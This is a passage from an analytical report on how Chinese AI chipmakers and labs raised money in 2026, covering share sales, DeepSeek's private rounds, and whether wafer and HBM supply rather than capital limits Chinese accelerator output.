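As with CXMT, YMTC's share sale could raise far more than planned. The company wants to sell between 10% and 12% of its enlarged share capital for 33 billion yuan, which would value it at 275 to 330 billion yuan, less than three times its annualised first-quarter profit. 财新网's *国产闪存龙头长存控股科创板IPO获受理 拟募资330亿元* (2026) suggests that its market value could easily pass 2 trillion yuan.

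YMTC's share sale stalled in the autumn. The company had planned to start allocating shares to strategic investors around the start of November, but an internal memo put this on hold, citing "various factors", according to a Reuters report relayed in *中 최대 낸드 업체 YMTC, 6.8조원 상장 계획 보류* (박, 2026). People close to the company said the listing might slip to the first half of 2027. The same article cites a Financial Times report that the CSRC had informally told banks to delay new IPOs and large sales by major shareholders until the market recovered.

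Figures for November fit that account. Five companies listed on the mainland that month and together raised 3 billion yuan, the least since March 2025 and down from 10.9 billion in October, according to 王 (2026), in *IPO月报｜11月A股首发上会数略有回升*. Eight applicants withdrew, three of them from the STAR Market, and only one company filed to list in Hong Kong. The listing committees still approved all six companies that came before them, including xFusion, a server maker that wants to raise 8 billion yuan on ChiNext. Committee approval does not set a listing date, so regulators can slow the supply of new shares without rejecting any applicants.

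In July, seven months after its Shanghai IPO, MetaX confidentially filed for a second listing in Hong Kong to raise more money and aimed to complete it by the end of the year, according to Chan (2026), in *Chinese GPU start-up MetaX confidentially files for Hong Kong listing*.

### DeepSeek's private money

DeepSeek raised almost as much from private investors in two rounds as all the companies in the table raised from public investors. The first round closed in June 2026 and raised around 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The founder, Liang Wenfeng, was the largest backer, despite speculation that the Big Fund would lead the round. The only sizeable state investment listed in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) was 980 million yuan from the National AI Industry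 Investment Fund, compared with about 10 billion from Tencent and 5 billion from the battery maker CATL.

The second round was twice the size of the first, at 105.5 billion yuan according to press reports, which put the valuation at 615.5 billion including the new money. DeepSeek has not published the amount, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Company-registry filings give the reported figure some support, because they show that the new investors' holding vehicle owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, and 17.3% of 615.5 billion is about 106 billion.

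DeepSeek's second private funding round valued the company at 510 billion yuan before the new money, about a quarter more than in June, even though the STAR 50 index of technology shares lost 40% over roughly the same months. Some of the investors may have been buying access to DeepSeek's models rather than betting on its value. According to *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), most industrial investors cared more about possible cooperation, and DeepSeek left almost no room to negotiate its terms. Outside investors again received no votes. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining the holding structure.

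State money still rose from 2% of the first round to about 27% of the second, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*, an article based on reporting by The Information. The second-round money, about 28 billion yuan, came from China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and several state-backed financial firms. That is more than half of the combined total raised by MiniMax, Denglin and the six chip designers in the table, and it came without a public prospectus.

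Adding DeepSeek's rounds to the share sales would count some money twice. CXMT and SMIC both invested in the second round, and MetaX put money into a fund that did. Money paid for CXMT shares in July could, in principle, have reached DeepSeek by November. The amounts are small compared with the totals, at 1 to 3 billion yuan for each of the industrial companies in this group, but the investments are odd because the point of letting chip companies list was to pay for chips.

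DeepSeek is also moving towards a stock market listing. It seemed in no hurry in June, but it has since reportedly asked CITIC Securities to prepare a STAR Market IPO, and a person with knowledge of the matter confirmed this to the newspaper National Business Daily. A CITIC subsidiary paid roughly 8 billion yuan for about 7.7% of the holding vehicle, so CITIC stands to gain from the listing as both banker and shareholder.

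### The larger payers

The internet platforms spend more on compute than any group that sells shares. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion a year. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance spent about 150 billion yuan on capital projects that year and planned 160 billion for 2026. Tencent's capital spending in 2024 was about 77 billion yuan. These figures add up to roughly 354 billion yuan a year, but they are a year or two old and date from a period when everybody was increasing spending.

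Most of the money for the compute bill comes from the platforms' income from shopping, advertising and games, but they also raise money from investors. Alibaba raised about $3.2 billion from a convertible bond in September 2025 and said 80% of it was for cloud infrastructure. The HK$80 billion share placing it planned in August 2026 was worth about 69 billion yuan, more than CXMT's entire share sale.

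Huawei spent 179.7 billion yuan on research in 2024, according to its annual report. That total covers phones, telecoms equipment and car software as well as Ascend chips, and Huawei doesn't publish the split. If a fifth went to AI chips, which is only a guess, Huawei spent as much on them that year as the six designers in the table raised in the whole boom.

State telecom operators buy compute directly. China Mobile planned to spend 37.3 billion yuan on computing in 2025, about a quarter of its capital budget. That excludes its 8 billion yuan stake in DeepSeek, which may well become a customer of China Mobile's data centres.

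Banks and bond buyers mainly fund large borrowers. In January 2025 Bank of China, one of the biggest state banks, promised the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan of finance over five years. The pledge includes loans, bonds and equity, and nobody publishes how much has gone to data centres. In May 2025 the central bank and the CSRC opened a dedicated channel for technology bonds. It best suits banks and large state companies, since bonds suit a young GPU designer no better than bank loans do. Small companies can still get money this way if a bank or an investment firm sells the bonds and passes on the proceeds.

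Local governments contribute land, grants and cheap electricity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. No one records the subsidy as investment, but it makes less efficient domestic chips worth running.

Share sales and Zhipu's bond would pay for about 11% of a compute bill of 439 billion yuan, made up of the platforms' 354 billion, China Mobile's 37 billion and the 48 billion that Zhipu and MiniMax might spend. The true figure is probably lower, since Zhipu will spend its money over several years and the total leaves out DeepSeek and the other telecom operators. But if Alibaba completed its placing and spent all the proceeds on data centres, the figure would rise to about 27%.

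### Beside American spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, by Tom's Hardware's count. The 2026 plans that Fortune reported in October total as much as $740 billion. The closest Chinese equivalent, the three platforms' 354 billion yuan (about $53 billion), is around an eighth of the American figure for 2025. The full year of share sales in the table would cover less than two weeks of the four American companies' planned 2026 spending.

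Adding the share sales and both DeepSeek rounds to the platforms' spending raises the Chinese total to about $100 billion. But that total mixes money spent in one year with money that companies will spend over several. It also includes Chinese AI labs and chipmakers, while the American figure leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and the American chipmakers. Comparing only the two countries' platforms covers less of the spending but is fairer.

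Exchange rates matter less than the size of the gap, but they complicate the comparison. On the day CXMT began trading, Xinhua converted its share price at about 6.79 yuan to the dollar, while *CXMT debuts with record A-share IPO* (Ma and Tao, 2026) converted its market value at about 7.16. Using one rate instead of the other changes CXMT's market value by $25 billion, almost as much as all the money in the table. The yuan has also strengthened since 2025, so the same yuan budget is now about 7% larger in dollars.

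Prices within China matter more. Land, construction and engineers are cheaper there than in the United States, so economists who adjust for local prices use a rate near 3.5 yuan to the dollar. That rate would almost double the Chinese figures in dollars, but it is wrong for accelerators, which often cost more in China because US controls make them scarce. DeepSeek doubled the target for its second funding round partly because the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising, according to The Information.

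Higher chip costs and lower costs for everything else can cancel out. Suppose chips make up 60% of the cost of an American data centre, and that in China the same computing power costs 50% more while everything else costs 40% less. A data centre that costs 1 in the United States would then cost 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.14 in China, so the same budget would buy 1 ÷ 1.14, or about 0.88, of a data centre there. If chips cost double the American price, the result falls to about 0.69. These prices are invented, but under any plausible ones the Chinese platforms remain several times behind.

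Capital spending is also an imprecise measure of spending on AI compute. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery vans. Capital spending excludes rented compute, so when Zhipu pays Alibaba for cloud services, the cost appears in Zhipu's research budget and the servers appear in Alibaba's capital spending. Adding the two would count the same machines twice. Some of ByteDance's data centres are in Southeast Asia, so they may add to Chinese companies' compute without adding to compute in China.

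### Which companies would build anyway?

A rough comparison of what each company raised with what it earns suggests that neither CXMT nor YMTC needs the stock market while memory prices stay high. But memory prices do fall, and both companies lost more than 16 billion yuan in 2023, so the proceeds are useful insurance against the next slump. Cambricon's profit for the first nine months of 2026 almost matched what it had raised in October 2025.

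Huawei, ByteDance, Tencent and China Mobile would also keep spending on compute through a long closure of the IPO market. Alibaba would too, though perhaps more slowly, given how much it wanted to raise in August.

The younger chip designers depend much more on share sales. Moore Threads raised enough to fund about six years of research at its 2022–2024 rate of spending, but the money may not last that long, because its costs were growing and each new chip generation tends to cost more than the last. MetaX raised 4.2 billion yuan in its first listing, and its plan for a second so soon afterwards suggests that this sum won't last long either.

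Enflame shows how a chip designer can stop depending on investors. Until 2025 it relied on their money because it spent far more on research than it earned. It then expected revenue of 2.3 to 3 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, more than its total for the previous three years. It has shipped 160,000 of its third-generation products, and Tencent took about 30,000 of the previous generation. A large enough order from a platform funds a designer as an IPO would, except that the buyer has tested the chip. Chi's article quotes an analyst who notes that many designers are still losing money. For them, the capital budgets of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance may soon matter more than the STAR 50.

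Model developers depend on outside investors the most. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 was less than 1 billion yuan, while it raised more than 60 billion over the year. Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax has an older business to support it, so without new investors they would have to train fewer models or sell themselves to a platform. DeepSeek has shown that a developer can raise enormous sums privately, but its founder had 20 billion yuan to spare and its reputation let it turn investors away. MiniMax, whose Hong Kong shares were back near their issue price by October, could not count on a founder's wealth or a reputation like that.

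## Is money or manufacturing the limit on Chinese AI chips?

Chinese chip and AI companies raised about 171 billion yuan from share sales in a year, but even a well-funded chip designer has to wait for a foundry to make its processors and a memory company to supply its HBM. The scarcer component limits how many accelerators it can sell.

Processors begin as wafers, thin discs of silicon on which the foundry prints many copies of a circuit. The foundry cuts each wafer into separate pieces called dies. Some of them don't work, and the share that do is the yield. Large accelerators often combine two dies in one package, with several stacks of HBM beside them. So:

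accelerators = the smaller of (wafers × good dies per wafer ÷ dies per accelerator) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator)

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a designer gets 60,000 wafers a year with 24 good dies on each, and every accelerator uses two dies. The designer has processors for 60,000 × 24 ÷ 2 = 720,000 accelerators. If it can buy 2.4 million HBM stacks and each accelerator needs eight, it has memory for only 300,000 accelerators and can't use the processors for the other 420,000.

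| Change | Processors allow | Memory allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Designer raises 10 billion yuan | 720,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Foundry makes 50% more wafers | 1,080,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Memory makers double HBM supply | 720,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Memory makers triple HBM supply | 720,000 | 900,000 | 720,000 |
| Designer halves the HBM in each accelerator | 720,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |

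The 10 billion yuan won't raise output if the designer keeps the same design and its suppliers have no more to sell, but it would if a memory maker spent it on HBM production. A designer can also spend money on a redesign that halves the memory, as in the last row, though this takes time and the new accelerator does some work more slowly.

### How many processors can SMIC make?

Estimates of China's capacity for advanced processors differ by a factor of three or more. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported fewer than 20,000 wafers (presumably a month) at around 7 nanometres or better, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). The hardware site 3dtested projects 45,000 a month for SMIC alone by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A pseudonymous columnist, in 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, says SMIC is aiming for 70,000 a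 month on its main 7-nanometre process by the end of 2026, but the column is weak evidence because its figures for how SMIC divides the capacity among customers don't add up. The estimates probably differ partly because they cover different processes and partly because some count installed capacity instead of actual output.

Official targets are much higher. Nikkei's sources gave a target of 100,000 wafers within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030. UBS, quoted by Improve the News, heard of a target of 150,000 to 160,000 a month by the end of 2027. A second foundry, Hua Hong, has reportedly begun 7-nanometre production, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* forecasts that it will make only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

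Estimates of yield also differ widely. Tom's Hardware reports that four in five of the dies SMIC makes for Cambricon fail to meet their targets, while the 钛媒体 column puts SMIC's yield at just over 50% in 2025. Yield depends partly on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

Huawei has responded by shrinking its dies. Its 910C accelerator uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400. A standard wafer fits roughly 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones. If 30% of the larger dies work, about 48% of the smaller ones would work at the same defect density, so one wafer would give 24 good dies for the 910C or 69 for the 950. Each 950 has less computing power than a 910C, but a wafer of 950 dies would still provide almost twice as much in total. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* describes the same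 approach, small dies joined by advanced packaging, as a way to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI (summarised in Somala and Bye 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). The 2026 accelerators would need about 7,000 wafers a month at the yields in the last paragraph, if a fifth of the finished packages also fail, or about 13,000 at Cambricon's yield of 20%. Both are below Nikkei's 20,000 and far below 3dtested's 60,000. SMIC had to make fewer processors for the 910C because some came from TSMC.

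Processor wafers therefore probably don't limit Huawei, even though it also needs them for its phones, but they are more likely to limit other Chinese chip designers. Liang and Li's *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (2026) calls SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than design ability. Small designers have to compete for the capacity Huawei leaves, and the HBM shortage doesn't affect those that use other kinds of memory.

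### How much memory can Huawei get?

Epoch AI finds that HBM is what limits Huawei. It built its estimate of 1.5 million accelerators by asking how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory than HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
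| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these accelerators contain Chinese-made HBM. Half use no HBM, and a third use foreign stacks. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is speculative because it is based on unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors.

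The figure for Chinese-made HBM is also uncertain because Downing reported that Huawei hasn't named the maker of the HBM it ships. If that maker is neither CXMT nor XMC, the 240,000 figure is too high.

CXMT plans to expand HBM production quickly. At the end of 2025, it was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects 30,000 a month in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 by 2028. Huawei can use less in any given year than these figures suggest. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each year's rate only in December and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished accelerator, so a wafer started in August 2026 becomes one only in January 2027. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Huawei must also share CXMT's HBM with Cambricon,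 Biren, Alibaba and others, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% in 2026 and 65% by 2028.

Accelerators differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, counting each by its peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators equal about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore below 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the range. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

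The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is even more pessimistic about Huawei. It argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output. That implies a gap of more than 200 times, far above Epoch AI's overall figure of 25 times but close to its figure for chips that use only Chinese HBM.

### The case that capital speeds independence

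Money can ease the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Better yields account for part of that change, but most of it requires CXMT to install machines and convert production lines. According to MERICS, CXMT has expanded to three large factories and is planning plants in Shanghai with two to three times the capacity of its Hefei site. Its IPO proceeds can help pay for the new plants, although its profits might have been enough.

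Capital also pays for the failed dies a foundry produces while it learns to raise its yield. The foundry makes many wafers, finds out why dies fail and adjusts the process, and a chip designer with money from an IPO can afford to cover the losses in the meantime. If SMIC raised the yield on Cambricon's chips from 20% to 40%, Cambricon would get twice as many chips from the same wafers without a new factory. SMIC is making progress. Lee (2026) reported in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a teardown of the Kirin 9030, Huawei's flagship phone processor, showed SMIC had packed transistors more densely than before. The chip still used considerably more power than foreign rivals for the same work.

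Chinese companies are buying some kinds of chipmaking equipment that export controls don't cover. One example is machines for hybrid bonding, which joins stacked dies with tiny copper contacts. American rules don't cover most of these machines. Huawei plans to use the technique to stack two layers of circuits and get around SMIC's limited transistor density. At Besi, the Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding machine, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. YMTC, the flash-memory maker waiting to list in Shanghai, already uses hybrid bonding in its products.

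Chinese equipment makers need customers who will tolerate early faults. One of these makers, Naura, unveiled a hybrid bonding machine in March 2026. SMIC has been testing a lithography machine from the Shanghai start-up Yuliangsheng since 2025, and the memory maker JHICC lets domestic firms test tools on a working production line. Few commercial factories would risk their output this way without funding from investors willing to wait for returns. The Big Fund provides some of that funding as it shifts towards equipment.

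Funding several rival designers makes it more likely that one will find a design suited to what Chinese factories can make. Denglin, the designer that listed in Hong Kong in November, avoids HBM. It uses the low-power memory found in smartphones, puts more memory on the processor itself and writes software that reuses data instead of fetching it again. *In Nvidia's Shadow, a Chinese Chipmaker Takes a Different Route* (Lucia, 2026) reports that Denglin's revenue was 200 million yuan in the first four months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Its chips are better suited to company servers than to the largest models, and it held only 1% of its market segment in 2025. But Huawei made a similar choice with the 950PR, which accounts for half of Huawei's expected output.

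Money may bring the fastest gains in software, because hiring programmers doesn't require an export licence. Epoch AI described the software that Chinese chips have run on as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", and saw it as a second bottleneck alongside manufacturing. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that Huawei's software is already mature. In its September report, Epoch AI still puts Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's, but expects Chinese AI labs to improve it as they use it.

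### The case that money cannot buy what is missing

SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines at any price, so it has to print the finest patterns in several passes. According to the 钛媒体 column, this takes two to three times as long as TSMC's method and costs 40% to 50% more per wafer. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at a 5-nanometre equivalent or worse until at least 2030, with about half the transistor density of TSMC's best process throughout. A Chinese replacement for the ASML machines probably won't arrive before then. Yuliangsheng's machine is an older type, and MERICS notes that volume production often starts years after testing.

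Giving chip designers more money mostly raises prices when factories can't expand quickly. SMIC had its first $3 billion quarter in the spring of 2026, with 93.7% of its capacity in use and profit nearly triple that of a year earlier. It then told customers to expect "fairer pricing", according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). The utilisation figure covers all of SMIC's production, most of it less advanced, so it understates how scarce 7-nanometre wafers are. If fifteen designers each increased their budgets by half while the number of wafers stayed the same, they would pay 50% more for the same chips.

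SMIC planned to keep its capital spending roughly flat in 2026, at around $8.1 billion, according to TrendForce. It also faced longer waits for equipment. Demand was booming and SMIC's rising profits could help pay for expansion, so something other than money was probably limiting its investment.

Stacking circuits lowers yield because both dies in a stack must work. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die, about the size of the largest AI processors, would have a yield of only 12%. Roughly half of the phone-chip stacks would work (0.7 × 0.7), but only about 1% of the large ones, before any bonding failures. Huawei doesn't plan to put stacked circuits in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack much denser ones.

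HBM is a partial exception to the argument, because smugglers do sell it. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers could supply to Huawei would cost the company over $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible, and bring its output to about 11% of Nvidia's.

Nvidia's data-centre chips have also been getting faster, with computing speed doubling about every 1.4 years, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Huawei promises in its roadmap to double speed with each generation, roughly once a year. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 on paper, so if both companies kept to those rates, Huawei would need about nine years to catch up. Epoch AI expects the gap to widen first, to about 17.5 times in 2027, when Nvidia's next generation will be on sale.

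### Who gets the money, and when

Each side of the dispute is partly right, because the limit depends on the period and on who receives the money. In 2026 and 2027, extra money for Huawei or Moore Threads can't add many accelerators, because the memory and most of the wafers for those years depend on factories that already exist. Money for memory makers, foundries and their suppliers can add many accelerators, but later.

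A new production line at around 7 nanometres takes three to five years at the fastest, including buying the machines, tuning the process and raising the yield, according to the 钛媒体 column. This is the only published estimate of its kind for China, and the source is weak. If it is roughly right, a line funded in July 2026, at the height of the boom, would start volume production between mid-2029 and mid-2031. Turning its wafers into finished accelerators would take another five months. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, allow four more months between a chip's sale and its first use in a data centre. Money from the boom would therefore start adding to China's compute in about the spring of 2030 at the earliest.

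Converting or extending an existing line is quicker than building a new one. CXMT can move wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, and SemiAnalysis's figures imply that HBM will rise from 9% of CXMT's wafers in 2026 to 20% in 2028. CXMT gives up some very profitable sales of ordinary memory by doing this, so state shareholders may have to insist on the switch. The target Nikkei reported, a fivefold increase in advanced wafers within two years, is plausible only if most of the factories were already under construction, which would mean the money came before the 2026 boom.

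By 2028 the main limit on Chinese AI chips may have shifted from memory toward processors. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over Huawei into the amount of usable memory each company has and the computing power it attaches to each gigabyte, counting only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times the memory and 2.7 times the computing power per gigabyte, for a total lead of nearly 200 times. In 2028 those figures are 11 and 9, for a lead of about 100 times. If CXMT meets its targets, money will have closed much of the memory gap by then, but the processor gap will have more than tripled because China can't buy the machines it needs. Even on an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production in 2030, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

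Capital seems to help, but slowly. By the end of the decade, it can probably take Huawei from dependence on foreign memory to a modest supply of fully Chinese accelerators, which is a large part of what compute independence requires, but it probably can't bring Chinese output near the American level. An earlier Chinese lithography machine would narrow that gap more than another year of IPOs would.

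### How large is the gap now?

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. Cottier and Bye estimated in November 2026 that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They counted and measured the cooling equipment on the buildings in satellite images to estimate how much power the servers can draw, and inferred which accelerators were inside from the buildings' opening dates and Huawei's chip sales at the time. Their estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

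The range is wide, but even its upper end is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Comparing single sites is a poor guide to national totals, since China could spread its chips over many smaller centres. The comparison matters most for the largest training runs, which work best with the chips in one place.

Huawei's Horinger site cost about $6.4 billion, Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The roughly $26 billion that Chinese companies raised from share sales in a year would therefore pay for four such sites, if enough chips were available. Together, the four would have a little over a quarter of Colossus 2's capacity and need about 420,000 Ascend 910Cs, nearly all that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Even with enough chips, the sites would take time to build, as Huawei's buildings have taken about two years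 from the start of the shell to full operation.

Horinger is weak evidence that China can make AI chips without foreign parts, though. A teardown of the 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Much of the site's capacity therefore probably came from foreign parts that Huawei can no longer easily buy. The next building, due to open in December 2026, will probably hold 910Cs as well. The one after it, due in early 2028, will use the Ascend 950.

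The gap appears to be narrowing in places. In September, Huawei brought forward its Ascend 960DT by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, and CXMT announced mass production of its fifth generation of working memory, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper. Both are company announcements that don't include the number of chips to be produced.

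DeepSeek, a Huawei customer, provided better evidence on 1 December, when it released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips and said that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial user traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, in a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Half of the requests got the first token of an answer within 277 milliseconds, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens a second for each user.

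Those are good speeds, but caching helped a great deal. DeepSeek's servers had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input, so the chips had to read only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. The figures also don't measure how many cards DeepSeek has. Serving a model suits Huawei's chips better than training one, because serving often depends more on memory speed than on calculation speed. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for an Nvidia B300, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar.

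DeepSeek's experience supports the view that chips are scarcer than money. In April it said that its V4 model would have limited throughput until Huawei's Ascend 950 chips arrived in the second half of the year, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek expected to cut prices once Huawei made more of the chips. DeepSeek then raised more than 150 billion yuan, but in late October Shan and Patel wrote that it still "cannot buy the compute it needs".

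DeepSeek's own figures show why finance is not the obstacle. The company puts revenue at about 118 yuan per card per hour at off-peak prices. A card that stayed that busy around the clock would earn back the price Epoch AI assumes for it in about seven weeks, before the costs of power, servers, networks and staff. Few investments pay back that quickly, so a company that could get more cards would have little trouble raising money for them.

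Training on Huawei's chips is harder. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Epoch AI reports that it went back to Nvidia even after Huawei sent engineers to help. China Telecom has since trained its Xing model entirely on 910Cs, so large training runs on Huawei's chips are possible. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

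## How do government restrictions change the supply of capital?

Chinese AI labs are moving to Huawei's chips partly because Washington has made Nvidia's hard to get. Some American rules therefore bring customers to Chinese chip companies, while others make those companies' chips more expensive to produce. Investors in Chinese chip designers have to weigh both effects, and both governments keep changing the rules.

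### Protection and cost

Limits on Nvidia's sales in China reserve part of the market for Chinese chip designers, who point this out to investors. In the prospectus for its September IPO, Enflame described Nvidia's future sales in China as notably uncertain and expected local chipmakers' share of shipments to keep rising, according to Global Times' *Boom in hard‑tech IPOs testifies to China's chip innovation drive* (2026). A company selling shares has an incentive to stress this point, but domestic accelerators already made up more than half of the Chinese market by July.

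American limits on foundries, machines and memory hurt the same companies. Suppose an Nvidia chip sells legally in China for 200,000 yuan and a Chinese chip does half the work. If we ignore power and software, a buyer will pay up to 100,000 yuan for the Chinese chip. If it costs 40,000 to make, the designer earns 60,000 on each. Then Washington bans the Nvidia chip, and smugglers sell it for 300,000. Washington also cuts the designer off from TSMC, which doubles the designer's production cost to 80,000. The Chinese chip can now sell for 150,000, so the designer earns 70,000 on each, up from 60,000. But if its new foundry can supply only three-quarters as many chips, its total profit falls by an eighth.

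The prices are invented, but the last step matters most to investors, because a protected market is worth much less to a chip designer that cannot get wafers.

The natural way to find out which effect investors think is larger would be an event study, which compares a share's movement around an announcement with that of the wider market. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for software developers, counting how often they made their own working copies of public projects related to language models. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for Chinese-linked projects and by 0.012 for American ones, and the gap was widest around export controls. The study supports the idea that restrictions push Chinese developers towards technology they can run themselves,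 but it does not measure whether a new control raises the value of a company such as Moore Threads.

Shares in two model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell by 22% and 34% over the two weeks to 20 November, according to The News International's *US rules target Chinese AI firms with risk of 30% downturn* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Washington had just restricted rented compute, and Nvidia had stopped some shipments. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had fought to keep the Chinese market open, also resigned in that period, and AI shares were weak worldwide. The falls are consistent with chip controls hurting companies that buy compute, but they are poor evidence of how much.

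### Two governments and one Nvidia chip

Each change in American sales policy should move demand between Nvidia and its Chinese rivals. While Nvidia could still sell slower versions of its chips in China, Chinese developers mostly bought those. DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, for V3 and R1, the models that made it famous. Jin and colleagues note that Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on chips it had built for China when Washington began to require licences for the H20 in 2025. The requirement also gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to try domestic chips.

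After the January 2026 decision to consider H200 sales, the chips passed through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff. Beijing turned most of them away, even though the H200 is much faster than the H20 and should have pulled demand back to Nvidia. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China would rather build demand for its own chips than rely on better Nvidia hardware.

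In July, Beijing relaxed its restrictions slightly. It planned to let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy some H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000 (The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026)). The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so 200,000 of them would equal a little under a quarter of the computing power Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's 2026 accelerators. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to temporarily ease a shortage of training compute without giving up on self-sufficiency.

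Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that Washington had licensed more Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips but that deliveries were still negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Each company's American licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

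Even Nvidia's limited sales to China were large compared with the sales of listed Chinese chip designers. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion (about 16 billion yuan) of licensed data-centre chips to China in the quarter it reported in November, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Cambricon's revenue over nine months was 9.5 billion yuan. Nvidia then told investors to expect no more such sales.

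Import licensing protects Chinese chip designers from Nvidia, in addition to the protection they get from US export controls. Beijing can change it without asking Washington, so shareholders in Moore Threads face a risk from Chinese policy as well as American policy. If Chinese labs fall too far behind, Beijing can let in more Nvidia chips, which would reduce the designers' sales. Chinese state investors own stakes in both the labs and the designers, so they lose something whether or not Beijing lets in more chips.

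### The squeeze on rented compute

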